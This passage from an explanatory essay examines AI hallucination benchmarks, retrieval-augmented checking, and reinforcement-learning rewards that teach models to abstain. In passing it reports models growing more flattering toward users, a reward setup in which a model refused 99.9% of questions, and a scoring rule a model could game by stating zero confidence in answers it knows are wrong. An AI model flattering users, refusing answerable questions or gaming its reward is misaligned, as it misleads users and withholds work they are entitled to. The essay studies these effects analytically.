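| Nov 2025, v1 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| Nov 2025, v1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | about 49% |
| Nov 2025, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | about 85% |
| Spring 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Sept 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | about 73% |
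| Nov 2026, v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45–66% | 1–2% | 4% |
| Dec 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

For the first few months, the leading models improved by answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points soon after the launch, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, while a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 17%.

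The developer blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) gives five hallucination rates from the Artificial Analysis page: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. It concludes that very large models never learned to answer "I don't know".

The figure for Fable 5 is hard to reconcile with the September 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5 got 65% right, but it was not among the top three, so its net score was at most 43. It must therefore have answered at least about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly 60% or more of those it didn't get right. The blog may have used a different effort setting, or Artificial Analysis may have regraded the answers in between.

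Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy, along with 600 that it had published. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers, replacing the Gemini model used at launch.

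The definition of the hallucination rate did not change, so the 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and the 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon measure the same quantity. But they come from different questions, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across versions. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions probably don't explain the rise in accuracy from 67% for Fable 5.1 to 79% for Fable 5.2, though corrected answers may have helped a little.

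Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's model, then unreleased, had the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% right. The 45% threshold matters because very small models can have a low rate while knowing very little. One with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) has a rate of 8% on the new version, and in September one with about a billion had the lowest rate of all, 1%.

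Voss also writes that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which overstates its errors. The 4.2% is a share of only the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly, which are at most 55% of the total, so its error rate over all questions is at most 2.3%. Its accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its net score would have been among the top three.

### Knowing more and guessing less

A model's error rate is the share of questions it fails to answer correctly, multiplied by its hallucination rate. It can fall because the model answers more questions correctly or because it declines to answer more of those it would otherwise get wrong. Over the past year, Anthropic's best scores improved in the first way and Google's in the second.

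Claude 4.1 Opus failed to answer 64% of the questions correctly in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 failed on 21% a year later. The hallucination rate, which is the share of those failures that were wrong answers rather than declined questions, rose slightly, from about 49% to about 57%. Wrong answers still fell from 31% to 12% of all questions, entirely because the newer model answered more questions correctly. Google's models went from 53% correct to somewhere between 45% and 66%, while their hallucination rate dropped from about 85% to 4%. Their wrong answers fell from 40% to about 2% of all questions, nearly all because the newer model declined to answer more often. The change of version makes both comparisons less exact, but it could hardly account for a twentyfold drop in wrong answers.

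These are two of the remedies Kurzweil proposed to Joe Rogan, more memory and a model that recognises when it doesn't know. Fable 5.2 gives between 13 and 34 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon and about 10 more wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice once a wrong answer does more harm than some number of right answers do good. That number is between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy. At the penalty of 9 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme, Carbon would score at least 24 out of 100 and Fable 5.2 about −29, worse than if it had declined everything. (Nobody told the models about such a penalty, and Fable might have declined more if they had.)

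A model with Fable 5.2's knowledge and Carbon's hallucination rate would get less than 1% of these questions wrong. It isn't clear that a developer can combine the two, because a model that declines more questions usually gives fewer right answers, as happened in the experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

Fable's high hallucination rate is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong but declines only 10, so its hallucination rate rises to 50% even though the model has only improved. The error rate and the share of right answers are better measures for judging Kurzweil's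 prediction.

Artificial Analysis nevertheless includes the hallucination rate in its Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. This is roughly the penalty for errors within a main benchmark that Kalai and colleagues asked for. But with those weights, Fable 5.2's index score would fall slightly if the model replaced a refusal with a right answer. Subtracting wrong answers directly would avoid this.

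### Error rates that OpenAI publishes

AI companies also measure errors on their own test sets, often in long answers with many claims. In those tests, "hallucination rate" usually means the share of claims that are wrong, which makes the figures much smaller.

OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, compares seven of its models on three sets of prompts. On explanations of concepts, between 0.8% and 5.9% of claims were wrong, depending on the model. On FActScore, which asks for biographies and checks them claim by claim, the range was 3.7% to 37.7%. The higher rates on biographies fit the theory well, since many details of a person's life appear only once in the training text, while thousands of documents explain the same concepts. The companion chart, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, covers five of the models with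 web access, whose rates on biographies ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%.

OpenAI also runs a test on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with a grading model that can search the web. Aigazine, an online magazine, reports the results for three successive models with extended reasoning:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
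| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

So a model can get fewer than one claim in a hundred wrong and still make a serious mistake in one answer out of 17. The size of the improvement also depends on which earlier model is the baseline. GPT-5.2 gave about a third fewer answers with major errors than GPT-5.1, but only a fifth fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 gave more such answers than GPT-5.

Later announcements gave relative reductions in errors. One came on 5 May 2026, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT, according to the news site Signal and Syntax (2026). According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of sourced claims, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Neither percentage gives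 the number of errors that remain. A halved error rate would still be a serious problem if it started at 10%, but might not be if it started at 0.1%.

Testing a new model on prompts that earlier models got wrong, such as conversations flagged for errors, tends to exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each make a mistake in 5% of conversations, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a company tests them only on conversations the older model got wrong, the older model will have an error rate of 100% and the newer one about 5%, even though the newer model is no better. The effect is smaller in practice because real models share many mistakes, and it depends on which models made the flagged errors.

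It may also affect OpenAI's most striking figure. Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, released on 26 October 2026, cut the factual error rate by 69%, from 53.6% to 16.7%, at low reasoning effort. Blake attributes both figures to OpenAI's own benchmarks but doesn't describe the prompts or name the model that scored 53.6%. Since GPT-5.2 made major errors in only 5.8% of answers to ordinary prompts, the prompts behind the 53.6% baseline must have been unusually hard, or OpenAI must have counted errors very differently. Most questions people ask at work are easier than such prompts, so the benchmark doesn't support Blake's claim that businesses should expect an error rate of at least 16.7% in practice.

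### Old weaknesses, tested again

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) tracked many kinds of weakness across models, whereas a benchmark tracks one kind of question. They took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original tests on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and estimated how much of the original effect remained in September 2026.

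A finding counts as "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remains. By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. The expired findings include miscounted letters, Kurzweil's example of a "stupid mistake".

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely made up a reference, though some models still do. Queen and Zou therefore class the 2023 finding as "expired", but the label is fairly loose, since it would still apply if the rate had fallen only to 11%. The improvement is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that limited capacity was one cause of invented references.

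Models still hallucinate about niche subjects and invent software packages when writing code, but less than they used to. Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate applies to niche facts.

Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that the weaknesses lasted about 16 months on average. That average covers only the weaknesses that have disappeared, and some of the others have already lasted longer. The article also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still visible two years after publication, so a typical weakness lasts more than two years, and 16 months is too short an estimate for those that remain. Durations vary widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within six weeks, while a stereotyped description of Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

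The further claim in the article's headline, that models increasingly flatter users, is only partly right. Praise that follows the user's preferences did grow, but six of the eleven findings on flattery and deception no longer held. One of those six, that models tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, bears directly on factual errors.

Developers may also fix well-known flaws sooner than obscure ones. When a model is widely mocked for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", its developer has a strong reason to train it on such questions. Queen and Zou's sample consists of widely cited findings, so unpublicised weaknesses may well last longer than those in the sample.

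### How far the trend can be extended

On AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model got 40% of the questions wrong in November 2025 and 12% in December 2026, so the error rate halved about every seven months. If that pace continued, the rate would be about 0.4% at the end of 2029. It would reach one error in 5,000 in 2032, and at that level 99% of answers containing 50 claims would have no errors.

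The calculation is not very reliable. Its two endpoints come from different companies and different versions of the test, and progress between them was uneven. The leader's error rate barely changed between November and April, then fell by two thirds in eight months. Starting from Gemini 4 Carbon's 2% would make the date about a year and a half earlier, but Carbon reached that rate by declining many of the questions. A single training improvement of that sort can cut errors twentyfold and then bring little further reduction, so there is no reason to expect error rates to fall smoothly.

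Tests also become too easy quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds that models master within months tests that were expected to challenge them for years. Developers then have to replace the easy questions, as Artificial Analysis did in October. If a developer does this every year, the test will keep showing a substantial error rate, however rare errors become in everyday use. A test that keeps its old questions may instead understate the error rate, because models may see the published ones in training.

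When one model grades another's answers, the grader's mistakes matter more as error rates fall. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its graders in August, and scores rose slightly across the tests it had updated. A change that small hardly affects the result for a model that gets 40% wrong. But if a grader wrongly marks even 1% of answers as incorrect, those could make up half of the errors recorded for Gemini 4 Carbon. Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty, so the test can't reliably distinguish a model with a 1% error rate from one with none.

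Some test conditions make errors less likely than in ordinary use, and others make them more likely. Models taking AA-Omniscience are told that declining is better than being wrong, an instruction few users give. But the questions are far harder than most that people ask, and most assistants can search the web. So nobody can convert an AA-Omniscience score into the number of false statements a ChatGPT user sees in a week.

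Even a perfect score on the current test would not confirm the strictest version of the forecast. If a model answered all 3,000 questions correctly, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its error rate on such questions was below one in 1,000. To establish a rate below one in 5,000, the model would have to answer about 15,000 questions correctly, and the answer key would have to be just as reliable.

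## Experiments with search and supplied documents

One of Kurzweil's remedies was to check answers against a search engine, which most assistants can now do but closed-book tests leave out. Search removes most errors on short factual questions. It helps much less with long answers that cite their sources, because a model can find the right source and still misreport its contents.

### How retrieval works and where it goes wrong

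In retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds relevant documents first and a language model then answers from them. Researchers call tying an answer to documents in this way grounding. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give an example of a question that calls for it: in which month of 2017 did the European Medicines Agency grant orphan status to the drug with the number DB11978 in the DrugBank database? (Orphan status is for drugs that treat rare diseases. The answer is October.)

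The system starts by writing search queries. This question needs two, one to find out which drug has that number and one to look up the drug's status in Europe. A model that searches for the whole question at once may get pages that share the question's words but answer neither part. The search engine then returns a list of pages, which may not include the right one. If it does, the engine may supply only a few lines of that page and leave out a table further down that contains the date.

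Next the system ranks the pages it has found, since they may contain more text than the model can usefully read. A common method is to cut the pages into blocks and run each one through an embedding model, which turns text into a long list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If q is the list for the question and p is the list for a block, the block's score is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p)/(|q| |p|), which is 1 when the two point the same way. A block can score high because it is on the same subject as the question, even if it doesn't contain the answer. A passage about the drug's orphan status in the United States would score almost as high as the one about Europe.

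The system puts the best blocks into the model's input along with the question. It may drop the line that matters if it keeps too few blocks, and the model may overlook that line if it keeps too many. When the model writes its answer, it can mistake the date of the application for the date of the decision, or fill a gap from memory. Finally, it attaches citations, and a link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim, even if the claim is true.

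Systems of this kind have many settings that trade accuracy against running costs. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to check the claims of other models. For each claim, a model writes a search query and receives five candidate sources, and it can repeat this up to five times if it finds the evidence insufficient. In each round it opens at most two web pages and one PDF, and an embedding model picks out the most relevant 1,500 words or so. SAFE, an older checker, read only the snippets a search engine displays, so it could reject a true claim whose support was deeper in the page.

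### How the errors add up

Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finding an adequate page, the page has a 97% chance of being right, and the model has a 97% chance of reading it correctly. The chance that all three go well is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 85%. With these made-up numbers, the system can get about 15% of questions wrong even though no single step fails more than 10% of the time.

The result depends heavily on what the model does when the search fails. For 1,000 questions, assuming that a model without an adequate page always guesses wrong:

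| | Never notices a failed search | Notices half of them | Notices all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 847 | 847 | 847 |
| Wrong | 153 | 103 | 53 |
| Declined | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If the model noticed every failed search, about two thirds of the errors would disappear without any improvement in the search. The other 53 are harder to remove. About half come from pages that contain errors, which the model can't detect from the page alone. It would have to compare several sources, and that helps only if the sources didn't copy from each other. To get down to one wrong answer in 5,000, the pages would have to be right about 99.99% of the time, and the model would have to read them correctly just as often.

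Questions that need several lookups are harder still. One of Cheng and colleagues' questions requires adding the birth years of three Olympic boxers. If each lookup succeeded 85% of the time and failures were independent, all three would succeed about 61% of the time.

### When the model already has the right document

When the user supplies the right document, the model doesn't need to search and can fail only in reading it. Google DeepMind (2024) tested this with FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of 1,719 tasks. Each task has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. In one task, the document covers a dispute among American courts over medical marijuana prosecutions, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. The task writers avoided anything that needed expert knowledge or mathematics,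 so a careful reader could do all the tasks.

Judge models first check that a response addresses the request, so that a model can't score well by writing almost nothing. They then check the response against the document, and a single unsupported claim makes even a long response count as inaccurate.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%, and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The scores have a margin of error of about two points, so the best result had hardly moved in three months.

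A 26% failure rate for whole answers can still mean a low error rate per claim. If a typical response contains 20 claims and the errors are independent, Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 1.5% of its claims wrong. That is still about 75 times the rate of one in 5,000, on tasks where the supplied text contained the correct answer.

The scores also depend on the judges. Cheng and colleagues kept the original prompts for the second version of the test and changed only the judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3% on the first version, and the model scored 69.9% on the second. The two figures may come from different releases of the model, but most of the gap is probably due to stricter or more accurate judges. A reader who didn't know about the change could compare a score from early 2025 with one from 2026 and wrongly conclude that models had got worse.

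Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out a conflict of interest, since Google made the test suite and Google's model came first overall. Google kept some of the questions private to make cheating harder, and it lets other companies submit models. But Google also owns Kaggle, which runs the evaluations. The conflict worries me less because an OpenAI model took the lead in Grounding a few months later.

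Two newer models were less faithful to supplied documents than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, down from its predecessor's 74.2%, although it answered 76% of closed-book questions correctly, up from 63%. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, down from GPT-5's 69.6%. A model can therefore gain knowledge without getting better at sticking to a document, which weakens Kurzweil's inference that more capable models will be more reliable.

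Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, found the same pattern with summaries. It gives each model an article and asks for a summary no more than a fifth as long, with no inferences or outside knowledge. A detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

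After nearly two years, the best models had similar scores at the top of Vectara's ranking. In late 2025 the company replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, about half of them complex texts such as the manual for an electronic chip. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, scored 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. The small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with 3.3%.

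The rise came from the articles, since Vectara retested models from the old ranking. Rates were higher for complex articles and tended to increase with length. Part of the length effect may arise because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims. Vectara also sells the detection model that does the grading and a product that corrects hallucinations. If the detector wrongly flags paraphrases, it would penalise models that rephrase more. The ranking of models is therefore less certain than the finding that harder documents produce more errors.

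### Noticing that the answer isn't there

In the made-up chain, most of the avoidable errors came from failed searches that the model didn't notice. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested for a similar failure in August 2026. Each of its 204 questions is about a metric missing from the target document, and a model passes if it doesn't invent evidence for that metric. GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 passed every time, but its score isn't strictly comparable because it ran as an agent that could work in several steps.

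These are good results, but a completely missing metric is probably the easiest kind of gap to notice. Fan and colleagues found a related difference when they asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some fictitious and others real but obscure, such as paintings shown in local galleries. The models declined to answer more often when the work didn't exist. They tended to guess about the obscure works, perhaps because traces of them appeared in the training data and gave the models some chance of being right.

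If the same holds for retrieved text, retrieving a page that covers the right drug but a different continent is more dangerous than retrieving nothing.

### Short answers with search

With search, models can answer nearly all the questions on older factual tests. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with extended reasoning and web search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right, compared with about 70% for the best models of the same period without search. Because some of the test's questions are faulty, there is little room for a higher score.

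Cheng and colleagues therefore built a harder test, FACTS Search, with 1,884 questions that mostly need several lookups. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory and gave all the models the same search engine, so that differences in score would come from the models. The table shows the results alongside scores on the suite's closed-book test, which has different questions. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

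| Model | Right, closed-book | Right, with search | Wrong, with search | Declined, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 10% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 65% | 32% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% | 24% | 13% |

GPT-5 mini gave less than a third as many right answers as GPT-4.1 on the closed-book test, but with search it gave slightly more right answers than GPT-4.1 and less than a third as many wrong ones. Searching well and declining to answer some questions can evidently make up for poor recall. This counts against the weight Kurzweil put on memory but supports his other two remedies.

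Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure counts refusals as errors, but wrong answers alone also halved, from about 24% to 12%. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 85.6%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a gain of less than two points over Gemini 3 Pro.

### HalluHard

People usually ask an assistant for explanations and then ask follow-up questions. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test conversations of this kind, with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming.

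Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers published up to 2023, half of them highly cited and half obscure. The medical questions come from clinical guidelines, such as those of the British institute NICE. In each conversation, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on what the first model wrote. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations.

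The checking system described above then extracts individual claims from the answers and looks up the sources. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model wrote. Checking only that the source exists would miss some errors. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions were chosen to have answers that don't change.

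To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three fields with citations and checked five claims per answer, up to 1,500 claims per field. In programming they used all 200 and judged each response as a whole. A response failed if it used a software package, import or function that doesn't exist. The average across the four fields therefore combines results for individual claims with results for whole responses.

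| Share that failed | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search reduced the average by about 29% for GPT-5.2 and by half for Opus 4.5. Results were slightly worse with search in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 in law and Opus 4.5 in programming. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce differences of two or three points, so neither result is good evidence that search does harm. Search helped a lot in medicine and research but little in law, possibly because the models had already learned much of the law that a bar exam covers.

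HalluHard measures a kind of faithfulness error, in which the document a model chose to cite does not support its claim. The failure rates therefore do not show how many claims were false. Without search, a model has to cite from memory, and a true statement fails if the citation is wrong. Even with search, some failed claims may be true but missing from the cited page. A reader who checks the citations would still find about three in ten of Opus 4.5's claims unsupported.

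For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also counted invented sources separately from misreported ones. Search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell by a smaller proportion, from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. So search eliminated most invented sources, but many claims still cited sources that didn't support them.

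The difference between the two models may come from the kinds of sources they cited. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which neither model could open from the links it found. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which it could read in full. If this is the reason, a tool that opens PDFs would remove many of the errors without any change to the model.

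In the fields with citations, failure rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, which are still in the text they process before each reply. In programming, the failure rate fell as users moved from broad requests to fixing a particular function.

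More reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate, but not steadily. In law, without search, the rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The rate at high effort was well below the 35.6% it got with search at its default setting. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every effort level. Models that reason more also write longer answers with more references, which gives them more opportunities to make mistakes.

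Both models date from late 2025. Error rates on closed-book tests have fallen sharply since then, so current models may well do better on HalluHard too. But this isn't certain, because the results on supplied documents show that faithfulness to a source has not reliably improved along with knowledge.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell research tools to lawyers adopted retrieval early, and their products search collections of law instead of the open web. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of these tools in a study published in 2025. The tools made errors in 17% to 34% of cases, according to Chang (2026), in *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* ("Has the AI hallucination problem really been solved?"), a column on a Taiwanese news site. The column also gives a range of 58% to 88% for general language models on legal queries, but that range comes from separate research, so the difference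 can't be attributed to retrieval alone.

The tools in that study are now several generations old. The legal part of HalluHard is the nearest thing to a newer test, since it reuses the Stanford team's types of question. The two models with web search failed on 33.0% and 35.6% of claims. These rates are only weak evidence of a lack of progress, because HalluHard counts claims where the Stanford study counted answers, it treats a true claim with a bad citation as a failure, and its models searched the open web without access to a legal publisher's database. The results do suggest that giving a strong general model a search engine isn't enough to make its legal citations dependable.

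### Do closed-book scores still matter?

Fan and colleagues call it a common belief that web search can resolve hallucinations. If that is right, closed-book scores would be of little use in judging Kurzweil's forecast, since hardly anyone would use a model without search by 2029. Results on short questions support this belief. Models with search score close to the maximum on SimpleQA, and GPT-5 mini does well with search despite having little factual knowledge of its own. In OpenAI's charts from the launch of GPT-5, models also made far fewer wrong claims in biographies when they could browse.

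The case for closed-book scores is that an assistant doesn't search for everything. It has to decide when to search, and it is unlikely to do so when it is confident in a wrong answer. Even when it does search, it may fill in details from memory, as the unsupported claims in HalluHard suggest. A model with more knowledge or better-calibrated confidence will make fewer errors of both kinds.

Searching for every claim could avoid this, but it takes time and money. The search calls made by Fan and colleagues' checker cost about $0.11 for ten answers containing some 120 claims, or roughly a tenth of a cent per claim. The model that read the results accounted for the rest of the cost, and the whole process cost about a third as much as having an OpenAI model search the web itself. Two postgraduate students took around ten hours to check a similar set, or about five minutes per claim.

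A few cents matters little for a legal brief or a medical report, but it becomes a large expense for a free chatbot with many users. A service that gave a billion answers of that length a day would spend $11 million a day on search calls at that price, or about $4 billion a year, before paying for the model that reads the pages. Most chatbot answers contain fewer claims, and a large company would pay less per search. If Kurzweil is right that the price of computation halves every sixteen months, running the model to read the pages would also cost about a fifth as much by the end of 2029. The cost objection is therefore strongest today and for cheap, casual uses, where errors usually matter least.

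Accuracy is a more lasting limit. When judging whether a source supports a claim, the checker agreed with the human consensus 87.9% of the time, while the two students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Suppose a checker that is 88% accurate on both supported and unsupported claims reviews 100 claims, 30 of which are unsupported. It catches about 26 of those, misses 4, and wrongly rejects 8 supported claims. Of the 65 or so claims that remain, between 5% and 6% are unsupported, which is far below the original 30% but still nearly 300 times the rate of one in 5,000.

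## Experiments that train models to admit what they do not know

Even a model with search needs to recognise when it doesn't know something, which is Kurzweil's remaining remedy. Since 2025 several groups have tried to train models to do this by changing how reinforcement learning scores their answers. The training can cut errors by more than half, but the models usually give fewer right answers too. It has worked better on maths than on obscure facts.

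### How training rewards a lucky guess

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts each question several times. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce answers like the rest.

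Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question it can't answer. One is a lucky guess, four are wrong, and three are "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns −1, the average is −0.75. The lucky guess is 1.75 points above the average, while the wrong answers and the "I don't know" answers are all 0.25 below it. Training therefore reinforces the guess and discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. The habit of guessing then carries over to other questions, where the lucky answer is no use.

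### A separate score for abstaining

The simplest remedy is to give an abstention 0 points and keep −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward in the example is then −0.375, so training makes "I don't know" more likely and the wrong answers less likely. If most of the attempts had been right, the average would have been above zero, and training would have discouraged abstention. With this reward, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%, which matches the threshold for a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' formula.

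Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested the three-valued reward on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. These are Llama's averages over the four sets:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Without documents* | | | |
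| Before this training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| *With documents* | | | |
| Before this training | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 44% | 19% | 37% |

Without documents, the ordinary reward raised the error rate by ten points and eliminated abstention. The three-valued reward produced 43 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the ordinary reward, and 6 fewer right ones. With documents, it produced 29 fewer wrong answers and 8 fewer right ones. Qwen's errors without documents fell from 61% before training to 13%, and its right answers fell from 23% to 19%.

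The effect carried over to the three question sets that the models hadn't trained on, but less well to maths. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%. But it declined only 2.7% of the problems, so it still gave a wrong answer to more than four fifths of those it failed to solve. By contrast, a Llama model trained with R-Tuning, an older method that uses examples labelled "I don't know", declined 91% of the same problems.

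Rewarding abstention more makes the model more cautious. Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which raises the threshold for answering from 50% to 75%. On CRAG with documents, the share of declined questions rose from 24.0% to 33.7%, wrong answers fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. So about 63% of the answers the model stopped giving would have been right, though this comparison is rough because it involves two separately trained models. The figure fits the two thresholds well, since these should be the questions on which the model's chance of being right was between 50% and 75%. Each further step towards caution therefore loses more right answers for each wrong one removed.

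Training can also teach a model to refuse almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes experiments on agents that search for answers, in which a reward of only 0.05 for refusing produced a model that refused 99.9% of the time. This probably happened because a model rarely finds the right answer early in training, so the small but certain reward for refusing is worth more on average than trying to answer.

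Other groups disagree about how much the method reduces accuracy. *KARL* (2026) reports that the three-valued reward and several older methods reduced it significantly, and proposes a reward that adjusts to what the model knows as training proceeds. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. If that pattern holds, accuracy should fall less in the much larger models that most people use, but these experiments didn't test them.

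### Why honest confidence earns the most

A model can also answer every question and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and scored them by

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

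Let p be the actual chance that the answer is right. The model earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p, and −q² with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is p² minus the squared gap between q, the confidence it states, and p, its chance of being right, so it does best by stating q = p. With a 30% chance of being right, it averages 0.09 if it states 30% confidence and −0.40 if it states 100%. An honest model averages p², which rises with p, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

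The point for a right answer is essential. Without it, a model that honestly stated its probability p of being right would earn −p(1 − p) on average, but it could earn the maximum of zero by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

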